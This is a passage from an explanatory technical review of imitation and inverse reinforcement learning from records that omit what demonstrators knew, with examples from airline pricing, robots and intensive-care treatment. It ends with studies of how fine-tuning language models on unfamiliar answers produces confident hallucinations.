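Both algorithms beat cloning on a lunar lander and two simulated running robots, and with enough data they nearly matched the demonstrator on the robots. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the difference between a clone and the corrected policy in any state equals the average noise in that state. In the first table, for example, the clone charges $5 more than the staff's rule at a profit of $5, which equals the rise in costs. A large difference between the two policies is therefore a sign of hidden noise, provided that the instrument is valid and there is plenty of data.

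This setting fails the backdoor test that Zhang and colleagues applied to the highway. Swamy and colleagues can still recover the pilot's rule because they assume the noise adds to the action, which a causal diagram alone doesn't show.

### What happened in the ticket simulation

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket prices, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. The noise was severe, because the effect of costs on the price had a standard deviation of 1, while the staff's margin could only range from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means performing as well as the staff would without the noise, and 0 means performing no better than random pricing.

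An ordinary clone and a clone given the history both scored close to 0, since the history did not help while the noise remained. ResiduIL removed much of the noise and did better, but it could not distinguish between seasons, so it could only price for an average one. DML-IL came closest to the staff, especially when the cost effects lasted only one step.

DML-IL's advantage shrank as the researchers increased k from 1 to 20, and at 20 it did little better than ResiduIL. The record from 20 steps ago is a weaker instrument because it predicts the current profit less well, and it also contains less information about the current season.

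The methods ranked similarly on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An ant, a half cheetah and a hopper had to move at a changing target speed that only the demonstrator knew, while wind-like noise disturbed their states and actions. The researchers rescaled the robots' recorded positions according to the target speed so that it could be inferred. The choice of algorithm for solving the equation also mattered. Two established alternatives failed on the ant, and only one of them did well on the ticket data.

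### How long does the noise last?

The designer has to specify k, the length of time the noise lasts, for DML-IL. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of setting k too low in simulations where its true value was 10.

| Value of k given to the learner | Half cheetah, average score | Tickets, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
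| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A moderate error in k had little effect on half cheetah performance, which then dropped abruptly between 6 and 5, while the ticket scores fell steadily. The method remains valid if k is too high, because older history is still unrelated to the noise, but the instrument is weaker. A cautious designer would therefore choose a k somewhat above the best guess.

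Shao and colleagues say that one generally cannot determine from data whether an instrument is valid, although some tests provide indirect evidence. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, are more hopeful. They show that Swamy and colleagues' algorithms perform much worse when each disturbance affects three actions in a row instead of two. They then propose a test for choosing which past state to use as the instrument.

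For each candidate state, the method finds a rule whose errors average zero given that state, then checks whether the errors are independent of it. If the errors averaged zero after both high and low past profits but varied more after high ones, for example, the candidate would not be valid. In simulations where the noise lasted between three and seven steps, the test eventually picked a valid state more than 80 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent on the two running robots.

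The test works only under further assumptions. Zeng and colleagues prove that if all the relationships are linear and all the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, every candidate passes, valid or not. In a linear model, at least some of the noise must therefore be non-Gaussian. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' warning, because a designer would still need to know something about noise that nobody observes. Zeng and colleagues' model also leaves out private knowledge like the staff's, so it solves only the part of the airline's problem that comes from noise.

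### What the repair costs

Ruan and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply here, because Shao and colleagues assume more about the hidden facts. How well the method works in practice depends on those assumptions holding. Assuming additive noise is reasonable for costs, which add up in money, and for wind, which pushes a drone off course by some distance. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it often isn't reasonable in healthcare. The noise also has to fade within a known time, so the method would fail if fuel costs rose permanently and nobody recorded the rise.

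Even when the assumptions hold, the learner never recovers what the staff knew. Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how much total reward it can lose compared with the demonstrator:

loss ≤ T² (c × e × ν + 2δ)

T is the number of steps, e is how far the learned rule is from satisfying the equation, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. The number ν measures how weak the instrument is and never falls as k increases. The last term, δ, measures how much about the season remains unknown even to someone with the whole history, so more recordings can't reduce it, though they can reduce e.

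If the history makes an ordinary week, when the staff would charge $100, and a festival, when they would charge $200, equally likely, the learner charges the average, $150. The staff would never choose that price, but it is tolerable for the airline. Averaging is much worse when the learner imitates a driver who swerves left or right around an obstacle depending on something the learner can't see, because the average of the two swerves is to drive straight into the obstacle.

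### When the hidden circumstances change

The learner still performs fairly well if the noise changes after training. Swamy and colleagues point out that their quadcopter would probably fly straighter than the pilot did if the day were less windy. A change in what only the demonstrator knew is a bigger problem. The price of $150 depends on how often festivals occurred in the records. If festivals became three times as common as ordinary weeks, the right average would be $175, but the learner could not work this out from the old records.

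*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a change can be disastrous even if the learner gets the missing facts back. In one example, a robot helps disabled people to dress. The expert saw how patients differed in build, impairment and preferences, but the recordings leave this out. The robot can see these differences when it meets a patient, and it can practise, but it gets no reward signal and doesn't know how common each kind of patient was in the recordings.

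In a simplified version of the problem, every patient has one weak arm, and the robot can start with the left sleeve or the right. In the recordings, the expert started with the left sleeve 70 per cent of the time. The expert may have always started with the weak arm, if 70 per cent of those patients had a weak left arm. Or perhaps only 30 per cent had a weak left arm, and the expert always started with the strong one. Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly. A robot that picks the wrong one will start with the wrong arm for every patient, even though it can see which arm is weak.

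The general theorem covers tasks that have at least as many possible hidden circumstances as actions, and in which those circumstances don't affect what each action leads to. Every such task has two policies that can't be distinguished using the recordings, and each is the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another. Tagor and colleagues' robots could avoid crashing by ignoring the compass, but no choice of inputs would help the dressing robot.

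If the robot knew that 70 per cent of the recorded patients had a weak left arm, it could rule out the second explanation. But if it knew that the patients were evenly split between weak left and weak right arms, it still couldn't choose between the explanations, because under both, the expert would start with each sleeve half the time. So the ambiguity can exist even when circumstances haven't changed, and it gets worse when they have changed in ways the robot doesn't know about.

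The problem disappears if the hidden circumstances affect only how to reach the goal and not what counts as success. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a policy is then optimal if it visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert did, as long as the recordings include every circumstance the learner will meet. They tested this in a grid of rooms where the recordings omitted the position of the walls. The learner did about equally well whether or not the walls had changed. If the circumstances affect the reward only slightly, the loss is small.

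The results were worse in their experiment with a simulated recommender system, where the recordings left out users' interests and other characteristics. The imitator achieved the best possible score when the mix of users stayed the same. As the mix changed, its score fell until it was following one of the worst possible policies, though it still appeared to be doing well by its own training measure.

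A reward signal helps because the learner can check which explanation is right. The dressing robot can try starting with each sleeve and find out which works better. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose an algorithm that combines this trial and error with the recordings. In each round, it reweights the recordings to resemble the robot's current behaviour as closely as possible, which partly corrects for the different mix of patients. It then trains the robot on the real reward plus a bonus for resembling the reweighted recordings. They prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy however much the mix has changed, again provided that the recordings cover every kind of patient the robot will meet.

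In all four simulated tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and giving drinks), robots that used the recordings learned better policies than robots that used the reward alone, though the proof doesn't show that the recordings speed up learning. In one of the changed populations, 70 per cent of patients had a tremor, compared with 20 per cent of the patients the robot would serve. Correcting for the change in population often improved the policies considerably.

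## Hospital treatment records: missing observations or bad decisions?

In the airline and dressing examples, the designer knew that the demonstrators had seen more than the recordings show. Someone training a learner on hospital records often can't be sure of that. If two patients look the same on paper but receive different treatments, one doctor may have noticed something that nobody wrote down, or one doctor may have made a mistake.

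*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the records omit the readings. The patients therefore look identical in the data, and three quarters of them received B, so standard IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

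If the learner assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, the inferred rewards must satisfy

exp(R_B − R_A) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so R_B − R_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

An IRL learner that maximises this reward gives B to everyone, including the quarter who need A. It treats 75 per cent of patients correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the doctors. A clone that copies the doctors' proportions is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, but it gives A to one in four of the patients who need it.

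### Two explanations for the same records

The doctors may be careful and the records incomplete, as in the example. Or the records may be complete, with B better for every patient and the doctors carelessly choosing the wrong treatment one time in four. Both explanations predict the same 75/25 split, so a learner that considers them equally likely at the start will still do so after a million patients.

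To interpret the quarter of decisions it can't explain, the learner has to assume either that the doctors chose well or that the records are complete. Those decisions show that information is missing under the first assumption, and they count as the doctors' errors under the second. The learner can't use the same decisions to test both assumptions, which is a practical case of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general. Benac and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors' expertise, and they choose to trust the doctors.

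Repeated decisions help a little in telling missing observations from bad decisions. Suppose each patient is treated three times. If doctors choose A through random mistakes, only one patient in 64 will receive it every time, but if they choose it because of a lasting condition, one in four will. A long run of A is therefore evidence against random mistakes, though not against a doctor's habitual preference for A.

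### Trusting the records

Most earlier uses of IRL on clinical records assumed that the doctors made good decisions and that the data were adequate. *Participatory-informed preference optimization*, a simulation study of shared medical decisions, states the first assumption as a requirement of the method: clinicians must act optimally or nearly so, and their actions must reflect a coherent reward. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) inferred the rewards behind clinicians' use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in patients with sepsis, partly to find out whether the clinicians' true goals match their stated ones.

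*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) shows how hard it is to draw such conclusions. The study used MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, to examine when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. The reward had seven parts, including one for keeping vital signs in a safe range and a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator. The weights inferred from the doctors' decisions for these two parts were 0.26 and 0.28, about twice what equal weighting would give.

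On admissions not used in training, the resulting policy chose the same combination of ventilation and sedation as the doctors 53.9 per cent of the time. A policy with equal weights matched them 53.5 per cent of the time, and three policies with random weights matched them 14 to 24 per cent of the time. The records therefore rule out some weights, but they barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal ones.

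Yu and colleagues had first tried a different IRL algorithm, which did not converge. They attributed this to factors such as the patient's personal situation, a shortage of intensive care beds and the doctors' own preferences. A shortage of beds can affect when doctors take a patient off the ventilator, even though it is neither a medical fact about the patient nor a mistake.

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, trusted the records and looked for bad decisions. Two of the researchers, Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez, later worked on the 2026 paper that makes the opposite assumption. The 2024 study used MIMIC records of 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. The researchers fitted a reward function to all the treatments, then calculated how much expected reward each patient's clinicians had lost by not taking the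 best action under that function. In the main analysis, they discarded the half of the patients with the largest losses and refitted the function to the rest.

In the example with treatments A and B, this procedure would discard every patient who received A. The second fit would use only patients who received B, so the data would not limit how much better B could appear. The procedure works if unusual treatments are usually bad, but if doctors chose them because the patients were unusual, it removes the evidence of that.

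Bovenzi and colleagues found no significant link between a patient being discarded and dying in hospital (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). This would be expected if many of the departures were sensible responses to unrecorded facts, but it is also compatible with their suggestion that death is too crude a measure. They also report that Black patients with hypotension would benefit more than White patients from the consensus treatment. But they measure the benefit with the inferred reward, which already treats the consensus as correct. They acknowledge that there may be no clear consensus, and that a poor first fit could cause the method to discard the wrong patients.

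### Trusting the doctors

Benac and colleagues keep all the patients and calculate how much unrecorded information would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. Their method has two stages. The first is ordinary IRL, which finds one reward function r̄(x, a) for all patients, where x is the recorded condition and a is the treatment. The second stage freezes this function and gives each patient n a personal adjustment:

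r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}

Each μ_k is a point in the space of recorded conditions, such as a certain hour of the stay with certain test results. The function κ equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The number z_{n,k,a} is the amount that treatment a gains or loses for patient n near that point. The algorithm searches for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded treatments look nearly optimal.

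The shared reward stays frozen because the learner could otherwise improve the fit by changing its estimate of what doctors want for all patients. For the same reason, a penalty keeps its predictions for a patient with no adjustment close to its first-stage predictions. The adjustment counts once per patient, not once per hour, so a hidden fact that affects twenty decisions doesn't count twenty times.

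The size of the adjustment is meaningful only on a fixed scale. If the reward contained a term φz and the learner could choose both numbers, φ = 1 with z = 4 would have the same effect as φ = 1,000 with z = 0.004, so the learner could make z arbitrarily small without changing the reward. The method prevents this by fixing the height of κ at 1. It also fixes how noisy the doctors' choices are, because a smaller adjustment is enough to change a less noisy doctor's choice of treatment.

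In the blood pressure example, suppose the learner must give every recorded treatment a probability of at least 95 per cent. With β = 1, the chosen treatment must be ahead by ln 19 ≈ 2.94 points. B starts 1.10 points ahead, so the required adjustment is 1.85 for patients who received B and 4.04 for those who received A. The average over all patients is about 2.4. If β were 10, all these numbers would be a tenth as large, even though the doctors had made the same choices.

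The average of 2.4 shows how much would have to be missing from the records if the doctors were nearly always right. Careless doctors with complete records would also produce that average, so it doesn't show that anything is missing.

### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested the method in simulations where they controlled what was hidden from the learner. In the navigation tasks, the learner saw an agent's position but not the fact the agent used to decide whether to turn left or right. One task had a single turn. Another had two turns that depended on the same hidden fact, and a third had two turns that depended on separate hidden facts.

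The cancer simulator involved 30 monthly decisions whether to give chemotherapy, and the researchers hid different measurements of the tumour. Both the navigation tasks and the simulator used 500 demonstrations per environment. The researchers also used MIMIC records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with hypotension. Every hour, clinicians could give a vasopressor, a rapid dose of fluid, both or neither. Unlike the records in the opening example, these include blood pressure.

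The table shows how often the learner's preferred action matched the demonstrator's. The navigation figures cover only the places where the agent had to choose a direction, because ordinary IRL was already more than 99 per cent accurate elsewhere.

| Task | What the learner saw or lacked | Match, shared reward only | Match, with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One turn, one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
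| Navigation | Two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Lacked one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Saw the month and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Saw only the month | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Saw all 14 clinical variables and the time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
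| Intensive care | Saw the time and some weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Saw only the time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the adjustment grew with the number of hidden facts but not with the number of turns. It also grew as the researchers hid more of the tumour measurements. In the intensive care data, adding weak predictors hardly changed it, while adding all the clinical variables cut it by more than half. So the method responds to information that matters for the decisions, rather than just to the number of variables.

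It can also show where information is missing. In the navigation tasks, the adjustments were concentrated around the turns. When the cancer learner observed only the month, the adjustments were largest near months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL made most of its errors. A hospital could use this to decide which moments of treatment to document better.

The simulated demonstrators were experts, so the simulations don't test what happens when the demonstrator is careless. The intensive care results can't test this either, because nobody knows what the clinicians saw. The remaining adjustment of 5.63 could reflect bedside observations, mistakes, disagreements among clinicians, or a mixture.

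Benac and colleagues compare the 90 per cent match in intensive care with 50 to 60 per cent for the strongest earlier methods on the same task. The 90 per cent figure also needs careful reading, because their method fits each patient's adjustment to the treatments that patient received. With large enough adjustments, it could reproduce any sequence of treatments, including a random one. A new patient has no adjustment yet, so the learner can use only the shared reward.

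The method doesn't recover the missing facts. It might reveal that something distinguishes the patients who received A, but not that the difference was blood pressure. It also isn't meant to produce a treatment policy. However, it doesn't need the causal diagram that the tests for the highway driver required. The researchers expect it to work poorly with many clinical variables, because the bumps in the reward would then be hard to locate.

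They suggest that a small adjustment supports greater confidence in using the records to evaluate new treatment policies. That confidence could be misplaced if a rare fact has serious consequences. Suppose one patient in 100 has a dangerous allergy to B, and the doctors give that patient A. Under the same 95 per cent rule, the allergic patient needs an adjustment of about 7.5 and the other 99 need none, so the average is only 0.075. This is about a thirtieth of the figure in the blood pressure example, but a learner that gives B to everyone could kill the allergic patient.

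### What happened to the patients

Patient outcomes can be a misleading guide to which treatment decisions were good. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when it helps. When the researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Hardly any such patients had gone untreated, and the algorithm rated this rarely tried option as potentially better than treatments with known poor results.

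Suppose patients in the blood pressure example recover at these rates:

| | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure (25% of patients) | 60% | 30% |
| Other patients (75%) | 70% | 90% |

In the records, 60 per cent of patients who received A recovered, compared with 90 per cent of those who received B. A learner without blood pressure data would infer from this that the doctors who chose A chose badly, although all of their choices were correct.

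A randomised trial would remove the confounding, but it could still suggest the wrong policy. With random assignment, 67.5 per cent of patients would recover on A and 75 per cent on B, so giving everyone B would look best. But 82.5 per cent recover when the doctors choose the treatment. If the trial and the records cover similar patients, the doctors' higher recovery rate shows that they used information missing from the records, which neither the trial result nor the doctors' choices could show alone.

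As with the drone's footage, the records can't show whether a confounder is missing, and Gottesman and colleagues say somebody with medical knowledge has to judge that. A learner can also lose information that the hospital did record. Gottesman's team summarised patients' measurements by sorting them into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The treatment policies learned from the new groups agreed with the original policy only 26 per cent of the time. Bovenzi and colleagues used a similar method to sort patients into 200 groups, so some of the variation they attributed to clinicians may have come from differences between patients in the same group.

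In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) use outcomes to test whether doctors know something that an algorithm's inputs leave out. Doctors had to decide which of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding to admit, and a standard risk score used nine facts about each patient. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts, then calculated how swapping the admission decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to reduce errors as to increase them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have increased the number of errors and two would have reduced it.

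So the doctors were using extra information, perhaps including whether a patient took blood thinners. But only 55 per cent of their decisions were correct, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60 per cent of the time. Doctors can therefore have private information and still make worse decisions than a simple rule, so a learner that must classify them as either "careful" or "careless" may be wrong either way.

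Even the lower accuracy isn't clearly a mistake. The doctors admitted 99 per cent of the patients who turned out to need it, along with many who didn't, and they may consider a missed bleed far worse than an unnecessary admission. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, and the purpose of choosing between A and B is to change it.

Other researchers have found evidence of real errors. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. Where the two differed, they used health outcomes to judge whether the doctors had made mistakes or knew more than the algorithm could predict from its data. They found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, a combination that financial incentives can't easily explain. They suggest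 that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

Rambachan (2022) shows in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that, without further assumptions, some combination of private information and preferences can explain any pattern of choices. A researcher can still test for prediction mistakes by assuming that certain facts affect the decision-maker's predictions but not her goals, and by assuming limits on the outcomes that nobody observed.

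Rambachan applied this to New York judges deciding whom to release before trial. Because judges received cases almost at random, Rambachan could estimate limits on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear in court if released. Some judges released groups of defendants who failed to appear more often than the upper limit for detained defendants. At least 20 per cent of judges made such systematic mistakes, which no private information could explain under those assumptions. The test relied on outcomes and on the way courts assign cases, and a learner that sees only states and actions lacks this information.

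### When clinicians want different things

Doctors may also disagree about which goals of treatment matter most. Suppose all the records are complete, three quarters of doctors care most about raising blood pressure quickly, and the rest care more about keeping fluid out of the lungs. The two groups would treat identical patients differently without anyone making a mistake by their own standards.

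Benac and colleagues assume one shared reward and attribute the remaining differences to missing observations. But their formula accounts for those observations by changing the reward, so a doctor who knew something more about a patient is mathematically indistinguishable from one who wanted something different. The same ambiguity affects other IRL methods, which explain such variation by inferring several reward functions and may misclassify a difference in knowledge as a difference in values.

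These interpretations call for different responses. If doctors disagree about goals, recording more measurements won't help, and a learner that adopts the majority's reward favors one side of a medical dispute. If they share a bias, such as giving too much weight to chest pain, a learner that treats their decisions as correct will reproduce the bias, and its designers may look for a fact that doesn't exist. If they were responding to something real, a learner that overrides their decisions will harm the patients whose cases were unusual.

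Reading the doctors' notes doesn't necessarily resolve this. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified 19 kinds of situation in which clinicians often treated similar patients differently. They reviewed the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from their algorithm's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as to reduce the vasopressor "as tolerated", but no reasons for specific actions, so the researchers had to ask other clinicians to suggest explanations. In one situation, the algorithm recommended both fluids and a vasopressor, but the patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so their doctors may have worried about fluid entering the lungs.

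That finding is a problem for *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which uses written accounts of patients' care as evidence of what treatment should aim for. These accounts can include facts missing from tables of measurements, but they don't include reasons that nobody recorded.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that an AI system learn while it is in use. The system recommends a treatment, and when a clinician overrides it, the system treats the override as information about its own recommendation rather than as a clinician's error. This is again a decision to trust the doctors. But a hospital could ask the clinician right after the override what she saw, what she was trying to achieve, and whether she would make the same choice again.

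## Language models trained on answers from people who know more

The people who write training answers for a language model leave only the text, which doesn't show whether a writer remembered a fact, looked it up or guessed. A hospital, by contrast, can ask a clinician what she knew when she overrode a recommendation.

Developers build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on questions paired with suitable answers, which people or other language models have written. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

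log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the question and y_t is the t-th token of the answer. This is behaviour cloning. The question and the answer so far are the recorded situation, and the next token is the action. The writer's knowledge influenced her choice of tokens, but the record leaves it out.

### A guess in a confident tone

The AI researcher Leo Gao argued in 2021 that a model trained this way will sound too sure of itself wherever the writer knew more than it does. Suppose somebody asks when a small town's bridge opened. The writer knows the date and answers "It opened in 1932". The model can only narrow it down to ten years, all equally likely. To imitate her as well as possible, it has to average over what she might have known:

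P(answer | question) = Σ_h P(answer | question, h) × P(h | question)

Here h stands for the writer's knowledge, in this case the year. Drawing an answer from this distribution means picking one of the ten years at random and then writing what someone who knew it to be the right year would write. The model therefore states a year as confidently as the writer did, and is wrong nine times in ten. It may then build on that year in the rest of its answer, much as the learner in the two-box game took its own guess as proof of where the prize was.

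The model's probabilities aren't overconfident, because it gives each year a 10 per cent chance and each is right 10 per cent of the time. But the reader sees only one sentence, and its wording suggests certainty.

The clone also admits ignorance as often as the writers did, which is too rarely if it knows less than they do. Suppose the writers know 95 per cent of the answers and write "I don't know" for the rest, while the clone knows only 60 per cent. If it can't tell which questions stumped the writers, it will say "I don't know" 5 per cent of the time and guess on 38 per cent of all questions.

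The reverse happens when the model knows more than the writer. It copies her requests for information it doesn't need, then ignores the information so that its decision is as poor as hers. Gao considered this less dangerous, although it could lead people to underestimate the model. One model can make both errors, in different subjects. A difference in skill can cause the same errors, even when no fact is missing. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates them will rarely use one either, even if it is bad at mental arithmetic.

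John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He described fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the facts stored in a model into answers. If the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the model already knows that it is science fiction, the model learns to state what it knows. If the question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never come across *Solo*, the correct training answer teaches it to answer without knowing. Conversely, training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information.

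The people who write and check the answers usually don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when another AI system writes the answers, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make up more facts.

### What a model copies when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this idea most directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. (A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a language model.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model made by Meta, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model answered it badly. They expected the model to learn one general-purpose response to such questions, whichever best fitted the unfamiliar training examples on average.

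In a multiple-choice experiment, researchers trained a language model on familiar questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and on unfamiliar questions whose answers they made half B and half C. The trained model favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

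They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answers to unfamiliar questions, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer those unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" answers in its training data, but they were assigned to questions at random, and how often it gave that answer didn't depend on the question's familiarity.

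These experiments support Gao's argument, at least for short questions and one fairly small model. They also show why it isn't enough for human writers to admit ignorance when they don't know an answer. The model needs examples that admit ignorance on the questions it can't answer correctly.

### How new facts damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled study of how fine-tuning on new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of example questions, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in repeated random samples. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized data sets with different shares of unknown facts.

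The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. With further training, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. For a copy trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end of training.

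The damage extended to types of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of something. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge didn't support. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" seemed to prevent the late decline. The model then answered fewer than 60 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 per cent.

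Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand. That accuracy peaked at 93 per cent, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown facts out.

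A method called self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points. The researchers first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training it on both known and new facts, penalising it for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the 15-point loss. The model might have copied the habit of answering whether or not it had the relevant information. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts displaced old ones. Or the new facts might have interfered with old facts that the network represents in similar ways.

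To separate these explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had no basis for the answers in either case, but it learned all of them. Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million combined names, but by no more than 4 points with any number of random identifiers.

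They also tested intermediate names, made by replacing one or two tokens of an invented name with pieces of an identifier. The table shows results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
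| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of the network's memory explains the pattern. When the network learns a fact about one place, the scores it gives to possible answers about another place change by approximately

change in score = push towards the new answer × similarity of the two places

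Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan. After enough such changes, Greece scores higher than Italy. Learning that a random identifier is in Greece raises the score of Greece just as strongly for that identifier, but barely changes it for Milan. This fits an earlier result summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

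So interference, rather than copied confidence, is the main cause of the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. A model that kept all its old knowledge and learned to bluff about everything else would therefore get a perfect score. Gao's argument is about that bluffing, so testing it requires a different measure.

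### Removing what the model cannot recall

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed claims from training answers when the base model did not seem to know them. They started with 3,468 questions and answers written by volunteers and used a helper model to split each answer into separate claims. For every claim that required factual knowledge, the helper model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted it. About 79 per cent of these claims passed. The helper model then rewrote each training answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

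The researchers fine-tuned the base model Qwen3 4B on the original and the rewritten answers. They tested the resulting models on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 real things and people, and on requests for biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared each claim with web pages or Wikipedia.

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: share of claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
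| WildHalu: number of supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| WildHalu: refusals | 2 | 55 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |

Training on the rewritten answers made the model more reliable but less informative. In the biographies, it made about 2,500 fewer supported claims and, judging from the percentages, about 7,000 fewer unsupported ones. Most of the questions it refused were about people and things that the ordinary model made up facts about, though it also refused some about well-known ones. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics and other general abilities fell by only 0.9 points.

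The rewriting changed several things at once, including how many refusals the training data contained. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims they kept.

| Known claims in training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
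|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

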